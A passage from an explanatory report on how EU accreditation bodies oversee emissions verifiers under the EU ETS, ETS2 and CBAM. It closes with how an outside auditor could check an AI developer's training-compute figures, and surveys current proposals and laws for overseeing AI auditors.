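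The effect of these powers depends mostly on how closely the Commission uses them. One observer, who cannot vote, has to follow about a dozen reports a year in fields ranging from medical laboratories to emissions. Ending the agreement would be so disruptive that EA can hardly expect the Commission to do it over one lenient decision. The Commission's influence over criteria and funding is probably more useful in ordinary years.

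Stakeholders are the second outside check. Article 10 gives them a right to take part in supervising the system but excludes them from individual evaluations, so an environmental group can't accompany the team to RvA. The EA Advisory Board met about twice a year between its second meeting in April 1999 and its 52nd in November 2024, according to its *Rules of Procedure* (2024). The board's observer at the MAC receives the same reports as the Commission's observer. Stakeholders can therefore raise concerns, but they can't share the confidential details with the people they represent.

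National governments, which have to monitor their NABs, can see more of an individual evaluation. EA encourages NABs to invite national authorities to observe the evaluation, and a government can send a representative to the MAC when it discusses the country's NAB. But the government may prefer a favourable result to an accurate one, because a suspension would make it harder for the country's laboratories and verifiers to sell their services abroad.

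The chain of oversight ends with officials who read reports about accreditors rather than about plants. They can replace or reform a failing institution, but to learn that it is failing, they still rely largely on the people who run it.

### Audits of audits

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the activity itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and a good result can reassure people while giving them little information about what happens in practice.

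Part of this is true of peer evaluation. An evaluator with four hours for a file can more easily confirm that RvA assessed Maasveld on time than judge whether RvA asked the right questions. EA's guidance lists the timing of assessments among its examples of what a report might confirm. A NAB could meet every such requirement and still employ assessors who are too easily satisfied.

The organisation scholars Ingrid Gustafsson and Kristina Tamm Hallström, who have studied how standards, certification and accreditation fit together, criticise the tendency to answer doubts about one controller by adding another. The new controller must also earn trust, and responsibility becomes harder to locate. In the case of the missing 18,000 tonnes, Maasveld could truthfully point to its accreditation, RvA to its peer evaluation and EA to its approved procedure.

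Their criticism is a reason for regulators to keep checking directly, but it doesn't make the upper layers useless. Power's criticism is most worrying in countries where regulators read few reports closely.

### The Commission's evidence

The Commission judged the accreditation rules efficient in 2022 after consulting people who use the system, as it did for its other evaluations. A laboratory that sells its services in ten countries knows from experience whether having one accreditation saves money. But most laboratories and manufacturers have no similar way to know whether peer evaluators overlook weak national accreditation bodies, because they never see the evaluators' reports.

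Efficiency is also different from accuracy. To measure accuracy, the Commission could send two separate teams to the same NAB and compare their findings, or have outside experts reassess a sample of verifiers after their NAB had passed its evaluation. It could also check whether NABs involved in later scandals had received warnings in earlier evaluations.

EA scheduled a re-evaluation of DAkkS for the second half of 2026, and under its guidance, evaluators should consider recent complaints when they choose which files to review. They could therefore examine how DAkkS supervised the firms whose staff prosecutors were investigating in the German climate-certificate scandal. If EA follows its usual practice, the public will learn only whether DAkkS remains a signatory, and in which fields.

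## Recognition across borders and extension to new kinds of report

When a NAB passes peer evaluation, every other EU country must accept the verifiers it accredits. This duty is known in EU law as mutual recognition. Maasveld, the fictional Rotterdam firm, can therefore sign an Irish cement plant's report under its Dutch certificate.

### What a country has to accept

Under Article 67 of the AVR, Ireland must recognise RvA's services as equivalent to those of other NABs that have passed. It must also accept Maasveld's certificate and respect the firm's right to work within its scope. Ireland therefore can't require a second assessment by INAB, the Irish accreditation body, before Maasveld visits an Irish plant.

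The duty concerns Maasveld's competence, so the EPA can still reject a report that Maasveld has approved.

A new NAB has provisional recognition during its first peer evaluation, provided that EA has found no breach of the AVR. Article 67 doesn't limit how long this recognition can last or specify how serious a breach has to be to end it. On a literal reading, one trivial breach would be enough, and because evaluators usually find several non-conformities, few new NABs would keep it for long. It would make more sense to count only breaches that the NAB fails to correct, but the text doesn't say so. A plant that hires a verifier accredited by a new NAB therefore takes a small legal risk.

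### When a foreign verifier is at fault

Suppose the EPA reads the cement plant's report and discovers the 18,000 missing tonnes. It asks for Maasveld's internal file and finds that the auditor never looked at the weighbridge's calibration record. The EPA can correct the plant's figure, but it can't suspend Maasveld. INAB can't either, because only the NAB that granted an accreditation can take it away.

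The EPA can complain to RvA without waiting for their yearly exchange of information, and RvA then has three months to respond. Article 68 adds another route, based on the EU's Services Directive, a general law on cross-border services. The directive lets a country inspect a foreign service provider on the spot, as long as it doesn't single the provider out for being foreign. If such an inspection shows that Maasveld is breaking the AVR, the EPA or INAB must inform RvA, which must treat this as a complaint.

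If RvA suspends Maasveld, it must notify the Dutch regulator, as well as the regulator and the NAB in every other country where Maasveld is carrying out verifications. A Belgian regulator would therefore learn that one of its plants needs a new verifier. RvA must notify them all again if it lifts the suspension or Maasveld wins an appeal. When a verifier is accredited outside its home country, its home regulator also receives the notices.

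RvA might instead decide that the auditor made an isolated mistake and ask only for better training. The EPA could then keep reading Maasveld's reports closely, or ask the Dutch government to act, since Article 66 makes each government responsible for correcting its own NAB. But it couldn't bar Maasveld from Ireland, because Article 67 protects the firm's right to work there while its certificate is valid.

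Maasveld can also keep signing Irish reports while RvA considers the complaint. If the EPA complains in May, it should have an answer by August, well before the next round of reports. If it complains in late January, RvA might not decide until after the plants' deadline of 31 March.

Leaving the decision to one NAB prevents the Netherlands and Ireland from reaching different conclusions about a firm's competence on the same evidence. But Ireland then has to rely on a Dutch body that collects fees from Maasveld and has no responsibility for Irish emissions. A country that uses many foreign verifiers therefore has good reason to check reports itself, as Ireland does.

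### What the United Kingdom lost

Recognition in the EU depends on more than an accreditation body's competence. When the post-Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, certificates from UKAS, the British accreditation body, lost their legal effect in the EU, even though UKAS was no less competent than before.

They didn't, because UKAS was no longer the NAB of a Member State. A few months later, the Court of Justice confirmed in the Caracciolo case that an accreditor outside the EU can't replace a NAB, even if it is equally qualified. The AVR requires a verifier to hold accreditation when it issues its report, so the change affected the reports for 2020, which verifiers were just starting on for plants in the EU.

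A British firm that wanted to keep its EU clients needed accreditation from a NAB. To apply, it needed a company in a Member State, because Article 46 of the AVR allows applications only from legal persons established under a Member State's law.

The UK also removed mutual recognition from its own rules. *Requirements concerning accreditation bodies for the accreditation of ETS verifiers*, the British version of the AVR's fifth chapter, omits the articles on mutual recognition, peer evaluation and the government's duty to correct its NAB, as well as the requirement that the accreditor belong to EA. The rules on independence, assessment teams and complaints keep almost the same wording. One paragraph still refers to a deleted provision on individual verifiers.

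UKAS nevertheless stayed in EA, which also has members from other countries outside the EU. Its peers can still vouch for its work, which may reassure a customer who is free to choose. But EA can't oblige Ireland to accept a UKAS certificate. Such an obligation has to come from EU law, which also makes each government answerable for its NAB. Peer evaluation is a condition of recognition, but it has no legal force in the EU ETS without these legal duties.

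At a summit in May 2025, the UK and the EU agreed to work towards linking their emissions markets, so that companies in either could use the other's allowances. A link would give the EU a direct interest in British verification, because a tonne of emissions left out of a British report would free an allowance that a plant in Poland could use.

However, the two sides could accept each other's allowances and still require their own verifiers. For Irish plants to use UKAS-accredited verifiers again, the agreement would need a clause equivalent to Article 67, and probably a replacement for the peer evaluation and correction duties that the UK dropped. The UK also agreed in principle to follow changes to the relevant EU rules, so it might have to update its version of the AVR, which still specifies the 2013 edition of ISO 14065.

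### Fuel suppliers and activity group 1c

The EU has recently extended the system twice, and how it did so bears on whether the system could cover AI auditors. The smaller extension is to ETS2, the EU's separate trading system for fuel used in buildings, road transport and some smaller industries. Fuel suppliers, which the AVR calls "regulated entities", have to report instead of drivers and households.

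The Commission added ETS2 to the AVR on 8 May 2024, and the new rules apply to emissions from 1 January 2025. The first reports that needed verification were therefore due in spring 2026. This gives verifiers and regulators time to find mistakes before suppliers have to surrender any allowances.

The Commission reused nearly all the accreditation rules. In many articles it inserted "regulated entity" after "operator" and "aircraft operator". The same NABs issue the certificates, and the rules on surveillance, complaints and peer evaluation are the same.

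Verification needed a new chapter because a fuel supplier doesn't burn the fuel it sells, so the auditor has no kiln or chimney to inspect. For ETS2, the AVR defines a "site" as the place where the company manages its monitoring and keeps its data on the fuel it has released for consumption, which may be an office. The auditor has to check how much fuel the company sold and how much of it went to uses that ETS2 covers. A heating oil dealer may know exactly how much it delivered to a customer, but not whether the customer used it to heat a house or run a farm machine.

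All of this work fits into a single activity group, 1c, whereas the older system has more than ten groups for installations. The Commission also started a separate count for the rotation of lead auditors in 2026, so the first compulsory breaks from a fuel supplier won't come until 2031.

An experienced verifier can add group 1c fairly cheaply, judging by the Czech accreditation body's estimate. It is harder to tell how many have done so, because EA doesn't break down its total for validation and verification by activity group. ETS2 may explain part of the recent rise in that total. Anyone who wanted the number for group 1c would have to collect it from the NABs' separate public databases, which Article 76 allows EA to combine but doesn't require it to.

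### Importers and the dispute over automatic accreditation

CBAM, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, was a much larger extension. It charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity abroad. The charge is meant to match the carbon price EU producers pay. It has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, and importers must submit their first yearly declarations by 30 September 2027, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *The EU CBAM and the role of accreditation*.

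Under CBAM, an importer can declare either the plant's actual emissions or a default value published by the Commission. The Irish EPA's *Accreditation and Verification* explains that declaring actual emissions requires a report from an accredited verifier, whom the foreign plant hires. A steelworks in India that emits less than the default value has reason to pay for verification, while one that emits more can let its customers use the default. Verifiers will therefore work mostly for plants that gain from a low figure, much as they do in the EU ETS, but under CBAM a plant that expects a high figure can avoid verification.

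Under the first version of the CBAM law, from May 2023, any verifier accredited under the AVR for a relevant activity group was automatically accredited for CBAM too. European co-operation for Accreditation objected that no NAB would have assessed these firms for CBAM or would monitor their CBAM work. It also described the two verification methods as "different and not compatible".

EA had an interest in this argument, since its members charge for assessments and would have lost control over who could verify, but the argument was right. An EU ETS verifier checks a plant's total emissions, while a CBAM verifier must check how many of those emissions belong to each kind of product. A steelworks that makes several products could report its total correctly and still assign too little of it to the steel it sells to Europe.

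The EU changed the law in 2025, and NABs must now consider any relevant accreditation that an applicant already holds, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and lets an EU ETS verifier apply to extend its accreditation to the matching CBAM groups. The NAB still decides whether the firm meets the CBAM requirements, and the Regulation doesn't specify which parts of the assessment the NAB can shorten.

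#### The new scopes

The Delegated Regulation creates 11 scopes of accreditation and matches most of them to activity groups in the AVR:

| CBAM scope | Goods or activity | Matching EU ETS groups |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cement, clinker and calcined clay | 1a, 1b, 6, 98 |
| II | Hydrogen and ammonia | 1a, 1b, 8, 98 |
| III | Nitric acid | 1a, 1b, 9, 98 |
| IV | Urea and mixed fertilisers | 1a, 1b, 98 |
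| V | Sintered ore, pig iron, direct reduced iron and crude steel | 1a, 1b, 3, 98 |
| VI | Ferro-alloys | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| VII | Unwrought aluminium | 1a, 1b, 4, 5, 98 |
| VIII | Iron, steel and aluminium products | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| L | Carbon capture, use and storage | 10, 11 |
| LI | Imported electricity | None |
| LII | Indirect emissions | None |

Indirect emissions come from generating the electricity that a plant uses. The AVR has no counterpart for indirect emissions or imported electricity, so a NAB can't rely on a verifier's EU ETS record for either. For the other nine scopes, the Regulation doesn't specify whether a verifier needs all the matching groups or only one. A firm accredited only for simple gas-fired plants in group 1a could argue that it may apply for an extension to cement, though a sensible NAB would then ask what the firm knows about kilns.

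#### What the Commission copied and changed

Maasveld would find most of the CBAM accreditation rules familiar. The Commission kept the AVR's limit on how long a certificate lasts, its yearly surveillance, and its deadlines for complaints and for verifiers to give notice of planned work. The grounds for suspension and withdrawal are nearly identical. The Commission explains in the recitals that consistency with the EU ETS reduces the administrative burden on everyone involved.

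Some of the changes correct weaknesses in the older rules. The AVR lets an assessor qualify through access to a colleague who understands data auditing, but the CBAM rules require the people who carry out the assessment to have that knowledge themselves. The CBAM rules also name the exact edition of the standard for verifiers, EN ISO/IEC 17029:2019. This prevents disputes over which edition applies, but the Commission will have to amend the Regulation to adopt a newer one.

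Other changes reflect the plants' location outside the EU. Lead auditors must be able to communicate effectively in English, and at least one auditor on the team must be able to work in the language of the plant's documents. NABs send their work programmes and management reports, in English, to the regulator in their own country, which shares them with the Commission and other regulators through the CBAM registry. Under the AVR, a NAB sends its work programme to the regulator of each country where its verifiers plan to work, but a plant in India has no EU regulator.

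#### A shortcut for the accreditors

EA succeeded in ending automatic accreditation for verifiers, but its own members kept a similar privilege. A NAB that has passed peer evaluation under the AVR is automatically exempt from a new evaluation for CBAM for up to four years, and its certificates are valid in every Member State during that time. The AVR included a comparable exemption when it replaced the earlier regulation in 2019, but for at most three years, and the NAB had to show EA that it complied with the new rules.

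The exemption is easier to defend for NABs than for verifiers. A NAB's main task is to judge whether a firm is competent, and it does this in much the same way for CBAM as for the EU ETS. Without the exemption, EA would also have had to use its few verification specialists to evaluate more than 20 NABs before they could all work normally. But the objection that nobody has assessed the new work applies to NABs too. A NAB that assigned the wrong experts to CBAM assessments could continue doing so until about 2030 before its peers had to check its work.

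CBAM at least sets a clearer penalty for failing a peer evaluation than the AVR does. A NAB that fails must stop all its CBAM accreditation work until it passes.

### Verifiers outside the EU

Under the CBAM rules, a verifier established outside the EU can apply to any NAB that offers CBAM accreditation. The Commission wanted more applicants and lower costs for foreign verifiers. CARES, a British certification body for reinforcing steel, has benefited from the change and announced on 25 November 2026 that RvA had accredited it (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026). If the UK and the EU fully link their emissions markets, British goods should become exempt from CBAM, and CARES would have to look for CBAM verification work in other countries.

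Caracciolo still applies one level up. A foreign firm can verify for CBAM, but a foreign accreditor can't accredit it.

The open choice of NAB fits badly with the EU's reasons for giving each NAB a monopoly. A German verifier has to apply to DAkkS because the Commission wants to prevent competition between NABs, but a Turkish verifier can compare several NABs and choose the one it expects to be most lenient. This isn't a serious danger while NABs have more applicants than they can handle, but it could become one if some start to rely on fees from foreign verifiers.

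A NAB that can't take a foreign applicant must explain why and supply a list of other NABs that might accept it. EA maintains this list and published the first version on 25 March 2026 (European co-operation for Accreditation, 2026). It named 21 NABs that intended to accredit CBAM verifiers. Seven of them were also willing to accredit firms outside the EU, though possibly only in certain countries.

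Accrediting verifiers abroad is also difficult in practice, because assessors have to watch them at work, and in Ukraine they can't do so safely. To deal with this, Sweden's NAB, Swedac, signed an agreement with the Ukrainian accreditor NAAU at the end of May 2026. EcoPolitic's *Sweden will assist Ukraine with the accreditation of verifiers under the CBAM* reports that foreign experts can't visit under martial law, so Swedac will base its decisions on NAAU's expertise. Semenova's *The technical details of SWEDAC’s accreditation of CBAM verifiers have been announced* describes NAAU as essentially a subcontractor with no influence on those decisions.

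Both descriptions can be formally correct. Swedac makes the decision and is responsible for it, as the AVR also requires when a NAB subcontracts work. But if only NAAU's assessors can visit a Ukrainian steelworks, Swedac will know little about the visit beyond what they write down, and NAAU will influence the decision through what it chooses to report. EA suspended NAAU in two other fields for several months in 2021, so Swedac has good reason to question its reports carefully.

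RvA has a similar agreement with TÜRKAK, the Turkish accreditor. On 5 October 2026, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) published EA-6/05, a document on cooperation between foreign and local accreditors, according to an EA notice. By then RvA and Swedac had been accepting foreign applications for months.

### How ready the system was by late 2026

The Official Journal published the Delegated Regulation on 22 December 2025, ten days before it took effect. NABs then had to train assessors and write procedures for rules that nobody had used. In early March, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) set up a task force of experts from the NABs that offer CBAM accreditation. EA says the task force's main job is to provide guidance so that NABs assess verifiers in a similar way. The European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation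 bodies* (2026) followed on 24 August and is not legally binding.

Several NABs opened before that guidance was ready. In July, according to Commission figures reported by GMK Center, 11 were accepting applications, and four of them also took applicants from outside the EU. The European Commission's *State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, from later that summer, gives a total of 13, although its country entries add up to 14. For October, the consultancy page GreenSutra's *Which National Accreditation Bodies accept CBAM applications?* reports newer Commission figures:

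| Date in 2026 | NABs willing to accredit | NABs accepting applications | NABs accepting applicants from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 21 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 10 July | 24 | 11 | 4 |
| Before 20 August | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| 7 October | 24 | 18 | 7 |

The six willing NABs still not ready in October were those of Croatia, Czechia, Hungary, Norway, Romania and Slovenia. Cyprus, Estonia, Ireland and Malta don't offer CBAM accreditation, so a verifier based there has to apply abroad. Luxembourg's ILNAS accepts CBAM applications even though it doesn't accredit EU ETS verifiers, according to *Verification of emission* on environnement.public.lu. A NAB can evidently start accrediting CBAM verifiers without experience of accrediting EU ETS ones, but it then has no EU ETS peer evaluation to qualify it for the automatic exemption.

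The verifiers took longer. EmiCert, an EU verifier controlled by the Chinese testing group CTI, appears to have been the first to announce an accreditation. The group announced it on 23 September and called EmiCert the first in the world (CTI华测检测, 2026). Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, announced an accreditation from Italy's Accredia on 8 October (必维集团, 2026). DAkkS accredited TÜV SÜD on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026), and CARES announced its accreditation a week later.

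At least four verifiers were therefore accredited by the end of November. The number is probably higher, because not every firm issues a press release. The announcements don't include how many plants each firm can handle before September 2027, and the number of firms is a poor measure of capacity because some are large and can send auditors to many countries.

A verifier may belong to a larger group, as EmiCert does, but this creates a risk that will be common in this market. If another company in the group has helped a Chinese steelworks write its monitoring plan, the CBAM rules forbid EmiCert to verify that plant. A NAB in Europe has to find out about such links between companies on another continent, and it will depend heavily on what the verifier discloses.

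The first accreditations came more than three years after the CBAM law of May 2023. The delay was partly deliberate, because only emissions from 2026 onwards need verification. Even so, the EU already had experienced NABs, more than a hundred EU ETS accreditations, a detailed regulation to copy, and methods for measuring the emissions of cement plants and steelworks.

The NABs granted these first accreditations before any plant had a full year of emissions to report under the new rules, so their assessors can't yet have watched anyone verify a complete report for 2026. They will get their first chance in 2027, in the nine months before importers' declarations are due.

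## What a compute auditor would check, and who oversees AI auditors now

Just as a cement plant reports the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits, an AI developer can report a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Lawmakers use it to decide which models need the strictest rules, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and because a developer can estimate the figure before there is a model to test.

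EU law requires developers of the largest models to estimate this figure, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to verify the estimate, as a compute auditor would.

### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose Hollin, a fictional French developer, trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It feeds the model 8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly six times the parameters times the tokens:

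6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Hollin can also start from its hardware. It used 10,000 chips for 28 days, or 2.42 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and manages only 40% of that maximum, a share known as utilisation:

10,000 × 2.42 million × 10^15 × 0.40 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The first calculation can overstate the total, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Hollin's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion, the total would be overstated tenfold. The second calculation depends heavily on utilisation. At 45% instead of 40%, the result would be 1.09 × 10^25.

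The close match between the two results may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the parameter-based estimate by the chips' theoretical maximum. If Hollin did that, its second figure would repeat the first. An auditor would have to ask for a utilisation figure that Hollin had measured separately.

### The laws that use the figure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose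 AI Models* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex that explains how to estimate training compute. WilmerHale notes that developers can use either of Hollin's methods if they document their approach and the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Hollin's estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 is just under the threshold, but with an error of 30% the true figure could be 1.26 × 10^25, well above it. For comparison, the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR) treats an error of 2% as material for a cement plant that emits more than 500,000 tonnes a year.

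Deciding what to count is harder. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Suppose 1.5 trillion of Hollin's tokens came from an earlier model of the same size. Generating them took about two operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding that to the first estimate gives 1.02 × 10^25, so Hollin has to notify the AI Office. An honest developer that overlooked this step would wrongly report its model as exempt.

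The guidelines also use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. According to Freshfields, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An auditor checking the modification might therefore need a figure that only a competitor knows. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead.

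California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Hollin's model would fall far below that.

### Evidence for a compute figure

A compute auditor would need Hollin's internal records, most of which would come from Hollin's own software. The Commission's guidelines give the formulas, but applying them doesn't verify the numbers entered.

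| Evidence | What it can show | What still lacks an agreed method |
|---|---|---|
| Model files and design documents | The number of parameters, and how many the model uses per token | Counting operations in unusual designs |
| Data records and training logs | The number of tokens, including repeated ones | Testing whether the logs are genuine and complete |
| Job schedules, cloud invoices and electricity bills | How many chips ran, and for how long | Linking chips and electricity to one model |
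| Chip performance data | Utilisation | Choosing where and how often to measure |
| Records of fine-tuning and synthetic data | Whether the developer counted every stage | Finding a stage that the developer left out |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its abstract describes hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute, the difficulty of applying them to complex designs, and the need for standardised methods. The basic arithmetic for estimating compute is therefore more settled than the methods for auditing it.

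Some of this evidence is fairly easy to check. An auditor with access to the model file can count its parameters directly. Cloud invoices and electricity bills come from other companies, so Hollin would find them harder to alter than its own logs.

Checking that the report is complete is much harder. If Hollin owns 50,000 chips and used 10,000 for the reported run, the auditor has to know what the other 40,000 were doing. They may have been running models for customers or running experiments, or they may have generated training data that Hollin left out of its report. To rule out an omission, the auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing over several months, and the records would reveal much of what Hollin wants to hide from competitors.

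### Where the AI Act uses accreditation

The AI Act provides for accredited assessors, but they deal with high-risk AI systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessment by a notified body is compulsory mainly for products that already needed it under other EU laws, and for some biometric systems whose providers haven't fully applied harmonised standards.

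Each government names an authority to designate and monitor its notified bodies, and can have its national accreditation body (NAB) do the assessment and monitoring. An applicant can show its competence with an accreditation certificate from the NAB or with other documents. But a notified body that assesses a medical device with an AI component doesn't verify how much compute went into any general-purpose model the component is built on.

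The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. It took on this role in August 2025 and gained full enforcement powers a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The model's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, must record the computing resources the developer used. If the Office suspected that Hollin had left synthetic data out of its compute calculation, it could ask to see the calculation.

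The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The AI Act requires them to have suitable expertise and be independent of AI developers, but not to be accredited. The Commission decides whether they qualify, so for compute it would both regulate developers and vet the outside experts.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The developer finds and hires the evaluator, and no NAB has to confirm that the evaluator is competent.

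### Certificates for AI management

An accredited firm can already certify an AI developer against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds.

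ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for firms that certify AI management systems. It adds requirements such as knowledge of AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Much as in emissions verification, an accreditation body assesses the firm and accredits it as competent to audit AI management systems, and the firm then audits the developer and certifies that its system meets ISO/IEC 42001.

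Neither document confirms a compute figure. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 might check that Hollin has a procedure for recording its computing resources and that someone is responsible for it. Hollin could follow the procedure and still leave out the synthetic data. An opinion on the figure itself would be a verification, and the general standard for verifiers is ISO/IEC 17029.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the American firm Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman to do this. The certification gives customers some assurance about Anthropic's management, but under the Caracciolo judgment, accreditation by ANAB couldn't replace accreditation by an EU country's national accreditation body where EU law required it.

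In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 gave Europe's national accreditation bodies a common standard for assessing firms that certify AI management systems. The EA Multilateral Agreement already covers management-system certification, so it didn't need a new branch. In November 2025, EA asked the Commission to require accreditation for all notified bodies. If the Commission agrees, assessors of high-risk AI systems will no longer be able to become notified bodies under the AI Act without accreditation, but this wouldn't create an auditor for compute.

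### Frontier AI auditing

Proposals for auditing the most advanced AI developers mostly concern safety, and compute is at most one of many things auditors would check. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a non-profit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

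The institute's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the same time. It calls for "rigorous third-party assessment" of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. In its abstract, the paper stresses "deep, secure access to non-public information" and argues that audits should cover more than products already on sale. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it, and its information security and safety decisions affect every model it builds.

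The same kind of access would let an auditor check compute. Training logs and chip records aren't public, and an auditor couldn't reconstruct them from the finished product alone. Even with access, it would still be unclear who should judge the auditor. AVERI develops and promotes methods, but it has no public authority to accredit auditors or stop a bad one from working.

### The White House accord

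SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire auditors before anyone has decided what makes an auditor suitable. They signed the White House's voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

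The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract, then receive no findings for a year.

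Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving open who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. As chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, Desai has a commercial interest in such requirements. Even so, the gap is real, because the accord gives no outside body the job of judging an auditor's competence. A board committee can ask whether the company hired an auditor, but the committee is part of the company being audited.

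### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also proposed rules for evaluators in a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

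*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were angry about the bill, fearing it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Evaluators would register with the department, but they would need no licence, and officials wouldn't have to find them competent first. The ban on payment by results removes the crudest incentive to please the developer, though an evaluator could still try to please it in the hope of getting next year's contract.

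An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft.

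### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

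The auditor must be independent and experienced, and must have access to the material it needs. The developer has to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But no state body has an explicit right to see that report (DLA Piper, 2026), which is probably where evidence of careless auditing would be. EU emissions regulators, by contrast, can ask for a verifier's internal file.

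### Licensed verification organisations

The most detailed plan for overseeing AI auditors is in the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 US House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would need an IVO only if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

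To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate. The IVO would then monitor the developer continuously. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it.

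The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A NAB, by contrast, doesn't have to withdraw an emissions verifier's certificate just because one of the reports it approved was wrong.

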